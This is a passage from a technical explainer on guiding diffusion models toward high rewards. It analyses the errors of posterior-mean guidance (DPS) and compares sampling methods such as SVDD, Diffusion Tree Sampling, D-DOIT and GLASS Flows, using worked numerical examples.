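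The missing terms matter because the tilted distribution gives more weight to the high-reward endings of each state. Suppose one state always ends with a reward of 1, while another ends with 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a plain value of 1, so a sampler that uses the plain value ranks them equally. At β = 1, however, the uncertain state has a soft value of 1.43, because the tilted sampler mostly takes its better ending.

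Adding the variance term back corrects this only when the reward varies little compared with β. In the first row of the table the variance of the reward is 18, so the corrected value would be −5 + 9 = 4, although the reward never exceeds 0. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series diverges there. In this example it converges only when 2s²/β is below 1, which means β > 2. At β = 10 the first three terms give −5 + 0.90 − 0.17 = −4.27, close to the exact −4.24.

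*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* notes that the soft and plain values agree to leading order in the scale of the reward. This expansion works when the scale is small, so it does not cover strong guidance towards reward.

### From the plain value to the reward of the mean

For the second replacement, expand the reward around x̂_0. The linear term averages to zero, since x̂_0 is the mean, and the next term gives

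E[r(x_0) | x_t] ≈ r(x̂_0) + ½ tr(H Σ_t)

where H is the reward's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, at x̂_0. So the error is about half the trace of curvature times covariance. In the example H = −2 and the covariance is 1, which gives −1. That is exactly the difference between −5 and −4, because a quadratic has no higher terms.

A bound follows if the gradient of the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for every x_0,

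r(x_0) ≤ r(x̂_0) + ∇r(x̂_0)·(x_0 − x̂_0) + (L/2)‖x_0 − x̂_0‖²

Averaging over the posterior removes the linear term, so the plain value exceeds the posterior-mean estimate by at most (L/2) tr(Σ_t). Ding and colleagues prove this upper bound. Applying the same argument to −r gives the matching lower bound, so the absolute gap is at most (L/2) tr(Σ_t). With L = 2 and a variance of 1, the bound is 1, which the example attains.

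For a neural reward model, L is hard to know and may be large, particularly at blended images unlike anything in its training data. The two-peaked example, where x_0 is −1 or +1, shows that the second replacement can fail badly even with a smooth reward. Suppose the reward is x_0², with b_t = 1 as before. Every clean sample then has a reward of 1, so the soft and plain values are both 1 at every noisy state. At x_t = 0, however, the posterior mean and its reward are both 0. At x_t = 0.5, the reward of the posterior mean has a slope of 0.73 in x_t, so guidance pushes the state towards +1 even though the exact correction is zero.

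### The bound in the DPS paper

Chung and colleagues bound a different quantity, the error in the likelihood:

|E[p(y | x_0) | x_t] − p(y | x̂_0)| ≤ C · max‖∇A‖ · E[‖x_0 − x̂_0‖ | x_t]

Here ∇A is the derivative of the measurement operator, and C is meant to be the steepest slope of the Gaussian noise density. The bound shrinks as the posterior narrows around its mean, as it should.

However, the printed constant is wrong for small noise. For a single measurement, a Gaussian density is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, where its slope is 0.242/σ_y². The proof puts the steepest point elsewhere, and its constant contains the factor exp(−1/(2σ_y²)). The experiments use σ_y = 0.05, which makes this factor about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the theorem as printed would imply that the approximation is almost perfect.

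With the correct slope, C is about 97. The density never exceeds 8 at that noise level, so for an operator with slope 1 the bound is trivial unless the average distance from the posterior mean is below about 0.08.

Even a correct bound of this kind gives limited reassurance, because guidance uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. In the quadratic example with m = −2, s² = 1 and β = 1, the h-function is 0.0028, and guidance replaces it with exp(−16), about 10⁻⁷. The absolute error is under 0.003, but the logarithms are −5.88 and −16, which differ by about 10.

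### The total error can have either sign

The first replacement never raises the value. The second raises it where the reward is concave, as around a peak, and lowers it where the reward is convex, as around the bottom of a valley. With a concave reward, the two errors therefore have opposite signs, and either can be larger.

The table shows errors in both directions. At m = 0 and β = 1, the posterior-mean estimate is too low (−4 instead of −1.88). At m = a, it is too high (0 instead of −0.55), because the average sample equals the target while the actual samples scatter around it. Changing only the temperature can also reverse the sign of the error. At m = 0 and β = 10, the estimate is too high by 0.24.

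So the posterior-mean estimate r(x̂_0) is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the soft value, and no constant correction can fix it. Its errors can also cancel in the value but not in the gradient used for guidance. Near β = 7.1, the estimate and the soft value are both −4 at m = 0, but the estimate's gradient is still 28% too large.

### Why the gradient overshoots

In the quadratic example, the gradient of the soft value with respect to m is −2(m − a)/(1 + 2s²/β), while the gradient of the posterior-mean estimate is −2(m − a). Guidance with the posterior-mean estimate is therefore too strong by a factor of 1 + 2s²/β, which is 3 when s² = 1 and β = 1. At x_t = 0, it shifts the score by 2 instead of the correct 2/3.

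When the posterior is Gaussian, all three gradients have the same form. Each one is the posterior covariance times some average of the reward's gradient, up to the factor a_t/b_t². The difference is where the average is taken:

- For the posterior-mean estimate, it is the reward gradient at the single point x̂_0.
- For the plain value, it is the average over the denoising posterior.
- For the soft value, it is the average over that posterior after tilting it by exp(r/β).

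The tilted posterior is shifted towards high reward, where the slope of a peaked reward is gentler. In the example it is N(4/3, 1/3), and the average reward gradient over it is 4/3. The average over the untilted posterior and the gradient at its mean are both 4. Descriptions of guidance tend to leave out the first replacement, but it causes all of the gradient error in this case. The second replacement only adds the constant s² to the value, which doesn't affect the gradient.

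The exact correction moves the predicted clean sample from 0 to 4/3, part of the way to the target at 2. Guidance at the theoretical strength moves it past the target to 4, where the reward is −4, the same as at 0.

Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues report that when they raised the guidance strength to improve the match with the prompt, images often became unstable, moving away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could correct them. Their alternative, backward guidance, optimises the predicted clean image directly for a few steps and then converts the change back into a noise prediction. In the quadratic example, running this optimisation to the end would put the prediction at 2, which is still too far but much closer than 4. Backward guidance also avoids backpropagating through the denoiser, so it loses the covariance factor that restrains implausible changes.

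In more than one dimension, guidance can also point in the wrong direction. For the reward −‖x_0 − a‖² and a Gaussian posterior, guidance is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2s_i²/β along each principal direction i of the posterior, where s_i² is the variance in that direction. If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01 and β = 1, guidance is three times as strong as it should be in the first and 2% too strong in the second, so lowering the overall strength can correct only one of them.

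### High noise and small temperatures

Both errors grow with the spread of the denoising posterior, which is widest at high noise. For the pretrained distribution N(0, 2) with a_t = 1, the posterior variance is 2b_t²/(2 + b_t²). At β = 1, the overshoot factor is 1.19 at b_t² = 0.1 and 3 at b_t² = 2, and it approaches 5 as b_t² grows. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* also states that the estimate may be substantially biased at high noise.

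A small β makes this worse, because the exact correction levels off as β shrinks and the approximate one does not. At x_t = 0 and b_t² = 2, the exact score shift is 2/(2 + β), while guidance uses 2/β. When β falls from 1 to 0.1, the exact shift rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and the approximate shift rises from 2 to 20. The exact shift can never exceed 1, however small β is, because the tilted posterior can move only as far as the best samples that x_t still allows.

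Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, find that the error in V_t/β, the quantity that enters the score, grows in proportion to 1/β. The quadratic example behaves this way once β is small, with the error rising from 37 at β = 0.1 to 395 at β = 0.01. At larger β the growth is less regular because the two errors partly cancel.

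One response is to skip guidance at the noisiest steps. Ding and colleagues guide only the last steps of a 20-step sampler and use the resulting actions to train a robot policy. On a simulated four-legged walker, guiding the last 10 steps gave the best returns. Returns were lower when they guided the last 5 and slightly lower when they guided the last 15. This fits the account above, but it doesn't isolate the posterior-mean error, because their learned critic may also be unreliable on the implausible actions that the denoiser predicts early on.

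The same team sets the length of each guided step using the sampler's noise level, keeps mainly the gradient's direction, and mixes in random noise. On another walking task, unscaled guidance did better than no guidance but worse than this version. We would expect this if the gradient usually points roughly the right way but its size is unreliable.

### Partial repairs

The overshoot comes from treating a spread of clean samples as one point, so the obvious repair is to put some of the spread back. Two methods from the literature on inverse problems do this, pseudoinverse-guided diffusion and Tweedie moment projected diffusion, both of which *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) cites. Each replaces the denoising posterior with a Gaussian centred on x̂_0. If A is linear, the likelihood of y given x_t is then also Gaussian, with mean A x̂_0 and covariance

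A Σ A^T + σ_y² I

DPS uses only the second term. Suppose a measurement observes one pixel directly with σ_y = 0.05, and the posterior standard deviation of that pixel is 0.5. Before DPS rescales the step, its likelihood gradient is too large by a factor of 1 + 0.25/0.0025 = 101. This helps explain why the method needed rescaling.

When the posterior is Gaussian and the measurement is linear, the Gaussian formula with the right covariance removes both replacement errors. Pseudoinverse guidance uses the same variance in every direction, so it corrects the typical size of the step but not the differences between directions. Tweedie moment projection uses the identity above to get the covariance from the denoiser's derivative, so it can also correct the step's direction. The full covariance matrix for an image is too large to store, so practical versions approximate it.

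Most reward models are not linear, so the Gaussian average has no exact formula for them. Loss-guided diffusion, which Song, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws several points from a Gaussian around x̂_0 and takes the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated rewards. This keeps the exponential and the average, so neither replacement is needed. The estimate still has sampling error and relies on the Gaussian assumption, and a reward model may handle a blurry prediction with added noise no better than the blurry prediction alone. Drawing the points from the denoising posterior removes the Gaussian assumption but takes more computation.

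How much the assumption matters depends on the reward. In the two-peaked example at x_t = 0, with the reward −(x_0 − 1)² and β = 0.1, the exact score shift is 1, the posterior-mean estimate is 20, and a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.95. The Gaussian removes nearly all of the error, even though the true posterior has two spikes. With the reward x_0² and β = 1, the Gaussian increases the error. The exact value is 1, but the Gaussian average of exp(x_0²) is infinite, because a Gaussian gives some weight to large values that the clean data never take.

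Other repairs change the sampler. Universal guidance repeats each step several times, adding fresh noise between repeats so that the image can recover from a bad guidance update. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) describes a decoupled sampler that does not use the step-by-step chain, because the incremental updates in DPS limit large corrections. A trained network can also predict the value directly from the noisy state, which skips the decoder and made DPS 3.7 times faster in the stitched-model paper.

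A general fix is unlikely. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves a lower bound for noisy linear measurements, which implies that methods of this kind must in general either sample from the wrong distribution or take prohibitively long. This is a worst-case result, so approximations could still do well on ordinary images.

### Why guidance often works anyway

Guidance with r(x̂_0) produces good images. Bansal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion with CLIP alone, giving the diffusion model no text, and got images comparable to those from its normal text conditioning. Their segmentation-guided images matched the requested layout almost perfectly. These results seem hard to reconcile with an error that can reach a factor of 20 in a toy example.

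Part of the answer is that the gap closes as denoising proceeds. Near the end, the posterior has shrunk around one image, so the soft value, the plain value and r(x̂_0) are nearly equal. In the last row of the table, where the variance is 0.01, the gradient is only 2% too large. Guidance acts at every step, so accurate late gradients can undo some of the earlier overshoot. They can adjust colours and textures, for example, but are less able to reverse an early choice between two compositions, because by then the posterior contains only one of them.

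The reward of the posterior mean, r(x̂_0), can have the correct gradient even when it differs from the soft value. If the reward is linear with gradient g and the posterior is Gaussian with covariance Σ_t, the soft value is r(x̂_0) + gᵀΣ_t g/(2β). When Σ_t does not change with x_t, the extra term is constant, so guidance is exact at every temperature. A reward that is nearly linear across the plausible clean samples comes close to this case. A large β also helps, because the soft value is then close to the expected reward, but replacing the expected reward with r(x̂_0) still requires low curvature or a narrow posterior.

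Tuning the guidance strength by hand hides much of the remaining error, because it can offset an overshoot that is similar across directions and noise levels. The rescaling in DPS does part of this automatically. Bansal and colleagues list having to tune the strength separately for each reward as a limitation of their method. For some complex rewards, they found no strength that produced images that were both realistic and a good match to the target, and they had to repeat each denoising step up to ten times. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, without a text prompt. Ordinary guidance then produced objects of the wrong category or in the wrong place until they added backward guidance.

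These results show that guidance can produce realistic images with high rewards, which is easier than sampling from the tilted distribution. If the guidance is three times too strong, each image may still look excellent. The excess changes how often each kind of image appears and how much the images vary, and measuring these effects requires a case where the correct distribution is known.

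## Choosing among candidate steps with rollout estimates

Gradient guidance needs a differentiable reward, which many scientific applications don't have. Docking programs, for example, simulate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein and return a score without a gradient. Gradients are also awkward for DNA sequences, because one letter can't change gradually into another.

The optimal kernel itself doesn't require a gradient. It is the pretrained transition reweighted by exp(V_{t−1}/β), so a sampler can propose several next states, estimate the value of each and choose among them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, introduced a method of this kind called SVDD, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. From a noisy state x_t, it works as follows:

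1. Draw M candidates for x_{t−1} from the pretrained transition.
2. Estimate the value V̂ of each candidate.
3. Choose one candidate with probability proportional to exp(V̂/β) and discard the others.

The sampler repeats this until it reaches a clean sample. It first chooses among M draws of the starting noise, so it reweights the starting distribution as the exact theorem requires. With exact values, the distribution of each choice converges to the optimal kernel as M grows.

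Li and colleagues recommend setting M between 5 and 20. Scoring the candidates one after another makes sampling about M times slower, and scoring them in parallel takes about M times the memory. The method chooses each sample's next step only from that sample's own candidates, whereas sequential Monte Carlo resamples across a whole batch. The candidates can also come from another distribution, such as a gradient-guided step, if the weights include the ratio of the pretrained probability to the proposal probability.

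### Two estimates of the value

SVDD has two variants, which estimate the value differently. SVDD-PM uses the posterior-mean estimate r(x̂_0), as DPS does, but doesn't take its gradient. SVDD-MC trains a network before any guided sampling. It runs the pretrained model many times, records the noisy states along each run, and fits the network to predict the run's final reward from each state. Because the loss is squared error, the network learns the plain value, E[r(x_0) | x_t].

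Neither variant runs new rollouts from the candidates during sampling. Doing so with 50 denoising steps, 20 candidates per step and 10 rollouts per candidate would take about 245,000 model calls for one image, while SVDD-PM needs about 1,000.

So neither variant estimates the soft value, despite the method's name. Li and colleagues note that a network could learn the h-function by fitting exp(r/β) instead, but they advise against it because the targets become extremely large when β is small.

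Their experiments also set β to zero in the selection step, so the sampler always keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. This removes β from the algorithm, leaving only M to control how strongly the sampler favours high reward. The plain value is the limit of the soft value for large β, while keeping the best candidate is the limit of the optimal kernel for small β.

Over a small step, the optimal kernel shifts the pretrained mean by σ_t²‖g‖/β along the value's gradient g. Greedy selection shifts it by a fixed number of standard deviations, on average 1.87σ_t for the best of 20 candidates, whether the value is steep or almost flat. Quadrupling the number of steps halves σ_t, which leaves the total optimal shift unchanged but doubles the total greedy shift. Greedy SVDD therefore searches for high rewards and does not target a fixed tilted distribution.

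### SVDD's results

Li and colleagues tested image, molecule and sequence models, with M = 20 for images and M = 10 for the others. The image model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its two rewards were compressibility (minus the JPEG file size in kilobytes) and a learned aesthetic score. The molecule rewards included drug-likeness and docking scores against four proteins. The sequence tasks used neural networks to predict the activity of DNA enhancers and how heavily ribosomes load onto RNA sequences.

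The 2024 preprint compares SVDD with DPS, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and best-of-N, which generates several finished samples and keeps the best. Best-of-N had about the same computing time as SVDD. The table shows the preprint's median rewards, where higher is better.

| Reward | Pretrained | Best-of-N | DPS | SMC | SVDD-MC | SVDD-PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −59.7 | −54.3 | −51.1 |
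| Aesthetic score | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.02 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.679 | 0.667 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Docking, protein parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 7.35 | 6.90 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| Enhancer activity | 0.121 | 1.807 | 3.782 | 4.28 | 5.074 | 5.353 |
| Ribosome load | 0.406 | 0.912 | 0.426 | 0.76 | 1.042 | 1.214 |

(The DPS figures for compressibility contain an error, since the preprint gives a top decile of −61.2, which is below the median.)

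The better SVDD variant has the highest median in every row, but its lead varies a lot. On enhancers it scores almost three times as high as best-of-N. On aesthetics SVDD-PM barely beats best-of-N, SVDD-MC hardly improves on the pretrained model, and DPS does no better than SVDD-MC. SVDD-MC and DPS relied on the same kind of trained value network for images, so a poor network may explain both results.

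SMC and SVDD-PM used the same posterior-mean estimate, so a better value estimate can't explain the gap between them. But SMC ran at a positive temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing within each sample.

Li and colleagues also checked the quality of 512 molecules that SVDD had optimised for ease of synthesis. All were chemically valid and 48% were stable, up from 29% for the pretrained model. But about 6% were duplicates, and by one measure of graph structure they were about three times as far from the test molecules as the pretrained model's molecules were.

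### The logarithm of an average

A sampler with enough computing time could estimate the soft value directly. It would run the random denoising chain k times from x_t and compute

V̂_k = β log[(1/k) Σ exp(r(x_0^(i))/β)]

where x_0^(i) is the clean sample from rollout i. The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of the h-function. Its logarithm is biased low, because an average that comes out too small lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

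To find the size of the bias, write the average as h_t(1 + δ). The relative error δ has mean zero and variance ρ/k, where ρ is the relative variance of a single rollout:

ρ = Var(exp(r/β) | x_t) / h_t²

Since log(1 + δ) ≈ δ − δ²/2 for small δ,

E[V̂_k] ≈ V_t − βρ/(2k)

In the quadratic example with m = 0, s² = 1, a = 2 and β = 1, the h-function is 0.152 and the average of exp(2r) is 0.0903. This gives ρ = 0.0903/0.152² − 1 ≈ 2.9, so the bias is about −0.145 with 10 rollouts and −0.0145 with 100. The random error is larger, with a standard deviation of about β√(ρ/k), or 0.54 with 10 rollouts and 0.17 with 100.

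With a single rollout, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the estimate is just r(x_0). Its average is the plain value, −5 in this example, compared with a soft value of −1.88. Increasing k therefore moves the expected estimate from the plain value to the soft value. (The approximation fails at k = 1, where it predicts a bias of −1.45 instead of −3.12.)

A small β makes the estimate depend on rare rollouts. In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, image C accounts for 5% of rollouts from pure noise but 91% of the average of exp(r/β). Ten rollouts miss C 60% of the time, and the estimate is then too low, at most 1.0 when the exact value is 1.27. If C appears even once, the estimate is too high, at least 1.42. As β approaches zero, the estimate approaches the highest reward among the k rollouts, which is correct only if one of them reached the best possible ending.

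More dimensions also increase the variance. If the quadratic example had ten independent coordinates of the same kind and the total reward were the sum of their rewards, their factors of 1 + ρ would multiply. Even at β = 1, ρ for the total reward would be about 800,000, and the average would need about that many rollouts for its standard deviation to fall to the size of its mean.

### Rollouts and candidates

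Using too few rollouts and using too few candidates cause different errors. Suppose a sampler runs k new rollouts from each of M candidates and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(V̂_k/β). The exponential cancels the logarithm in V̂_k, along with the bias the logarithm introduces, so the weight is the average of exp(r/β) over the k rollouts. Each candidate's weight is therefore correct on average, and the distribution of the chosen candidate converges to the optimal kernel as M grows, even with one rollout per candidate.

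The bias does matter when an algorithm uses the value itself, for example by picking the highest estimate or training a network on it. The bias is larger for candidates whose endings vary more, so it can change the ranking, which an equal bias would not. Greedy selection therefore tends to undervalue uncertain candidates that might end very well.

A finite M causes errors even with exact values, because the sampler can't choose a state it hasn't drawn. In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, the optimal first step goes to W with probability 0.94, but the pretrained model proposes W only 20% of the time. With five candidates and exact weights, the sampler chooses W in 64% of runs, since in a third of runs none of the five is W. With 20 candidates, it chooses W in 92% of runs. Greedy selection among 20 candidates chooses W in 99% of runs, which is more often than the optimal 94%.

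For small Gaussian steps, choosing among M candidates in proportion to their exact weights gives, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/M of the optimal shift, or 95% at M = 20. Estimating the weights from k noisy rollouts per candidate reduces the effective number of candidates to roughly M/(1 + ρ/k). With M = 20 and ρ = 2.9, one rollout per candidate leaves about 5 effective candidates, and the shift towards higher reward is about 20% too small. With ten rollouts per candidate, it is about 6% too small.

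Neither kind of extra sampling corrects a wrong value function. If SVDD-PM ran at a positive β with unlimited candidates, it would sample from the pretrained transition weighted by exp(r(x̂_0)/β), and would still have all the errors of the posterior-mean estimate.

### Reusing rollouts in a tree

New rollouts at every step are less wasteful if the sampler can use them again. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, store them in a tree. Each node is a noisy state with a value estimate, and its children are possible next states drawn from the pretrained transition. The root is an artificial node whose children are starting noises, so the method also reweights the start. Each iteration has four stages:

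1. **Selection.** From the root, move to a child with probability proportional to exp(V̂/β), and repeat until reaching a node that can take another child.
2. **Expansion.** Draw a new child from the pretrained transition.
3. **Rollout.** Continue with the pretrained model to a clean sample, add the whole path to the tree and score the sample.
4. **Backup.** Go back up the path and set each node's value to β times the logarithm of the average of exp(V̂/β) over its children.

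A state is allowed more children as it is visited more often, so promising states branch more. Once the tree is built, one can draw a clean sample by following the selection rule down the tree, without calling the model again.

The backup is the soft Bellman recursion with an average over sampled children in place of the integral. It counts each child once, however many rollouts pass through that child. Selection sends extra rollouts to promising children, so averaging over all the finished samples below a node would overstate its value. (The published pseudocode has a sum over children instead of an average, which would raise a node's value merely for having more children. The recursion and the proof use an average.)

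Jain and colleagues prove that, for a bounded reward and positive β, the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of iterations grows. As the number of rollouts grows, the estimates approach the exact soft values, and in that limit the cancellation argument for the optimal kernels applies. The image experiments branch at only five of the 50 denoising steps, but the argument still holds because several pretrained steps in a row also form a valid transition.

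A finite tree is still approximate. A node with few children has the logarithm bias described above, and the sampler can return only clean samples already in the tree. Jain and colleagues note that samples start to repeat when a user draws many more than the tree contains.

They tested the method by using a classifier to steer unconditional image models towards one class. The main measure was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. With a million model calls, the tree method's FID on handwritten digits was 0.014, compared with 0.039 for the best alternative, an SMC method with gradient guidance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 0.195 and 0.241. The tree method matched the best baseline's FID with as few as a tenth of the model calls.

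Ranked by reward alone, DPS would have placed above the tree method on CIFAR-10. Its average log-probability for the requested class was −0.002, close to the maximum of 0, while the tree method's was −0.305. But DPS had an FID of 0.486, and its images often looked unlike anything the pretrained model would produce.

A greedy version, Diffusion Tree Search, looks for one high-reward sample by following the child with the highest sum of value and a bonus for rarely visited children. On 200 text prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a human-preference reward, it matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the computation. With an aesthetic reward, SMC scored higher, but its images visibly exploited the reward, while those from tree search stayed closer to the prompts.

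Jain and colleagues suggest that the soft backup protects against this, because an improbable sample with a very high reward adds little to an average. That may be right at moderate temperatures, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft backup, since SMC ran at β = 0.1 and the paper's default is β = 1. In their text-generation experiments, a hard maximum over children worked best, and it lacks this protection.

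### Partly masked sequences

Discrete diffusion models for text and DNA usually start from a fully masked sequence and fill in the positions over many steps. Because every run starts from the same sequence, there is no starting noise to reweight. The h-function of a partly masked sequence is the average of exp(r/β) over the complete sequences that the pretrained model would produce from it. For example, suppose one position is left, and the model fills it with A 90% of the time and G 10% of the time. If A gives a reward of 0 and G a reward of 3, then at β = 1 the h-function is 0.9 + 0.1e³ ≈ 2.9, and the optimal kernel picks G with probability 0.69.

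If each step changes only one position, a DNA sequence of 200 letters has about 800 possible next states. A sampler could compute the value of each and follow the optimal kernel, but Uehara and colleagues note that this often takes too much computation. One shortcut is to approximate all the values at once with a gradient, which again requires a differentiable model.

*D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by sampling candidates, as SVDD does. For each candidate, it makes one model call to get a probability for every letter at each masked position, draws all the missing letters at once and scores the completed sequence. It then estimates the h-function as exp(r/β) for that one completion. This estimate keeps the exponential, and the reward model always receives an actual sequence rather than the posterior mean, which for a masked sequence is a table of letter probabilities.

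However, the method draws each missing letter independently. Suppose two positions remain and the pretrained model would fill them with AA half the time and TT the other half. Independent draws produce AT or TA in half the completions. If the reward is 2 for these mismatched pairs and 0 for the others, the true h-function at β = 1 is 1, but the estimate averages 4.2. Using more completions reduces the noise but not this bias.

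Other parts of the method also move its samples away from the tilted distribution. It smooths the distribution it draws candidates from without correcting the weights for this, and it can split a run into K copies and keep the best result. Wu and colleagues say that the exact guarantee does not apply to the practical sampler.

One test of D-DOIT was designing DNA enhancers for a human liver cell line. The high-budget version used 54,272 model calls per sequence, compared with 128 for ordinary sampling. It reached a median predicted activity of 6.19, compared with 0.17 for the pretrained model. SVDD-PM, given similar computing time and 416 candidates per step, reached 6.04. The two methods differed much more on accessibility in the cell, which neither was optimising. A separate predictor classified 92% of the D-DOIT sequences as accessible, but only 40% of those from SVDD-PM. Sequences with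 similar rewards can therefore differ greatly in how natural they are.

A lower-compute version of D-DOIT used 1,970 model calls per sequence and reached an activity of 4.49. Best-of-15 used a similar number of model calls and reached 2.22. However, D-DOIT also made 1,777 reward evaluations per sequence, compared with 15 for best-of-15, and took more than three times as long. On a harder task that required activity in one cell type but not in others, best-of-708 achieved much of the higher-compute version's gain in the same time. All of these scores are predictions and were not tested in a laboratory.

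Using two completions per candidate instead of one raised the final reward from 5.27 to 5.76 and took 41% more time. Using three raised it to 5.98 and took 81% more time than one. The third completion added less than the second, as we would expect if rollout noise weakens selection. Wu and colleagues also compared one-shot completions with ones that filled in the letters gradually, and found similar distributions of estimated h-values. This is reassuring about the independence assumption, but two sets of estimates can have similar distributions and still rank individual candidates differently.

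## Value gradients from samples of the posterior

The clean samples from rollouts can be used to estimate ∇V_t, the gradient that guidance adds to the score, as well as to rank candidate states. This estimate uses the rewards of finished images instead of the reward of the posterior mean. One formula for the gradient requires differentiating the reward, and another requires only evaluating it.

### Averaging reward gradients

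Suppose a sampler turns a noisy state x_t and fresh noise ε into a draw from the denoising posterior, x_0 = Φ(ε, x_t), and suppose Φ is differentiable in x_t. The h-function is then an average over ε:

exp(V_t(x_t)/β) = E_ε[exp(r(Φ(ε, x_t))/β)]

The distribution of ε doesn't depend on x_t, so we can differentiate inside the average. Taking the logarithm, differentiating and multiplying by β gives

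∇V_t(x_t) = E_ε[exp(r/β) ∇r(Φ(ε, x_t))] / E_ε[exp(r/β)]

where the gradient is with respect to x_t. With k samples, the estimate is Σ w_i ∇r(Φ(ε_i, x_t)), and the weights w_i are proportional to exp(r_i/β) and sum to one. To get each gradient, the sampler scores a finished image and backpropagates through the reward model and through Φ to the noisy state. Below, this is the weighted-gradient estimate.

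### Comparing two means

The other formula follows from the retraining argument, in which Tweedie's formula turns E*[x_0 | x_t], the posterior mean weighted by exp(r/β), into the tilted score. Subtracting the pretrained score cancels x_t and leaves

∇V_t(x_t)/β = (a_t/b_t²)(E*[x_0 | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t])

Guidance therefore points from the average final sample to the average weighted toward high reward. Estimating this difference requires only reward values, so neither the reward nor the sampler has to be differentiable. The reward can be a docking program, for example.

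For large β, the difference between the means is approximately Cov(x_0, r | x_t)/β. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, proves that the same covariance gives the gradient of the plain value exactly:

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (a_t/b_t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t)

### From one sample to many

With a single sample, the weight is 1 regardless of the reward and temperature. The weighted-gradient estimate is then the gradient of that sample's reward, and its average over ε is the gradient of the plain value. The mean-difference estimate is zero because the weighted and unweighted means are equal.

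The quadratic example shows both effects. At x_t = 0, with b_t² = 2 and β = 1, the exact gradient is 2/3, and an exact sampler is Φ = x_t/2 + ε. With one sample, the weighted gradient averages 2, which is three times too large, and the mean difference averages 0. With ten samples, they average roughly 0.8 and 0.6. Both estimates converge to 2/3 as k grows, the first from above and the second from below. The error at finite k comes from dividing by an estimated average, much as the bias of the k-sample value comes from taking the logarithm of one.

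A sampler can also subtract the network's estimate of E[x_0 | x_t] instead of the sample mean, as Potaptchik and colleagues do. With one sample, the gradient estimate is then zero only on average, because the sample scatters around the mean. This adds noise even when every ending has the same reward and the correct gradient is zero. Subtracting the mean of the same samples removes that noise.

The weighted-gradient estimate works poorly when the posterior has separate peaks. In the two-peaked example with rewards of 1 and 0, the exact gradient at x_t = 0 is 0.46 when b_t = 1 and β = 1. But any exact sampler for that posterior jumps from −1 to +1 at some threshold in ε. For almost every ε, a small change in x_t leaves the sample unchanged, so the pulled-back gradients are all zero. Image posteriors are continuous, but if they consist of well-separated clusters, most of the information about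 switching clusters comes from rare draws of ε near a boundary.

The mean-difference estimate gets this case right but has trouble in high dimensions. A reward gradient can point in any direction, whereas a correction computed from k samples must be a linear combination of the differences between them, which span at most k − 1 dimensions. If an image latent has thousands of dimensions and k is 16, most useful changes lie outside that span.

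Potaptchik and colleagues tried both estimates and got mixed results, roughly as expected. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with 128 samples per step, the mean-difference estimate was closer to the exact answer. On handwritten digits, the weighted-gradient estimate was much better. On ImageNet photographs, the mean-difference estimate was consistently worse than a simple search that also doesn't use reward gradients.

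### GLASS Flows: posterior samples without training

Both formulas require posterior samples, and the random denoising chain needs many steps to produce them accurately. Deterministic samplers need fewer steps but return only one final sample per state. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to get random final samples from a deterministic equation, using an unmodified pretrained flow or diffusion model.

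The method keeps x_t fixed and starts an inner generation from fresh Gaussian noise. All the randomness comes from this noise. The inner state z_s, at noise level s, follows a differential equation whose endpoint is a draw from the denoising posterior of x_t.

To follow this equation, the sampler has to know the average clean image given both z_s and x_t, but the pretrained denoiser accepts only one noisy image. The solution is to merge the two. Each is a Gaussian observation of the same clean image, so a weighted average of them carries all the information in the pair:

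S = (a_t x_t/b_t² + a_s z_s/b_s²) / (a_t²/b_t² + a_s²/b_s²)

S is the clean image plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/(a_t²/b_t² + a_s²/b_s²). This matches the noise at some less noisy level t*, so the sampler multiplies S by a_{t*} and passes it to the denoiser at that level. For example, two observations with a = 1 and a noise variance of 2 are equivalent to one with a variance of 1.

Holderrieth and colleagues prove that the endpoints follow the posterior exactly if the network is perfect and the equation is solved without error. Each inner step takes one network evaluation, and the merging adds almost no computation. The same construction can stop at a less noisy state, which gives a random denoising transition instead of a clean image.

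GLASS Flows tested its sampler by adding noise to generated ImageNet pictures and drawing from the posterior with between 2 and 50 steps. The sampler had a clearly better FID than the random chain at the same number of steps. With a classifier's log-probability as the reward, its value estimates also correlated more closely with a reference computed from 200 samples of 200 steps each.

The GLASS Flows paper tested its method on FLUX inside sequential Monte Carlo, with eight images in parallel, 400 network evaluations and the preference model ImageReward. It also reported scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions named in the prompt. Random-chain transitions scored 63.8 on GenEval, GLASS transitions scored 74.3, and best-of-8 with the ordinary deterministic sampler scored 71.8. The 74.3 depended on a tuned correlation between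 successive states, since GLASS Flows with the standard reverse transitions reached only 68.2. GLASS Flows supplied only the moves between resampling steps in this experiment, so the results are evidence for the transitions but provide little evidence about the value estimates.

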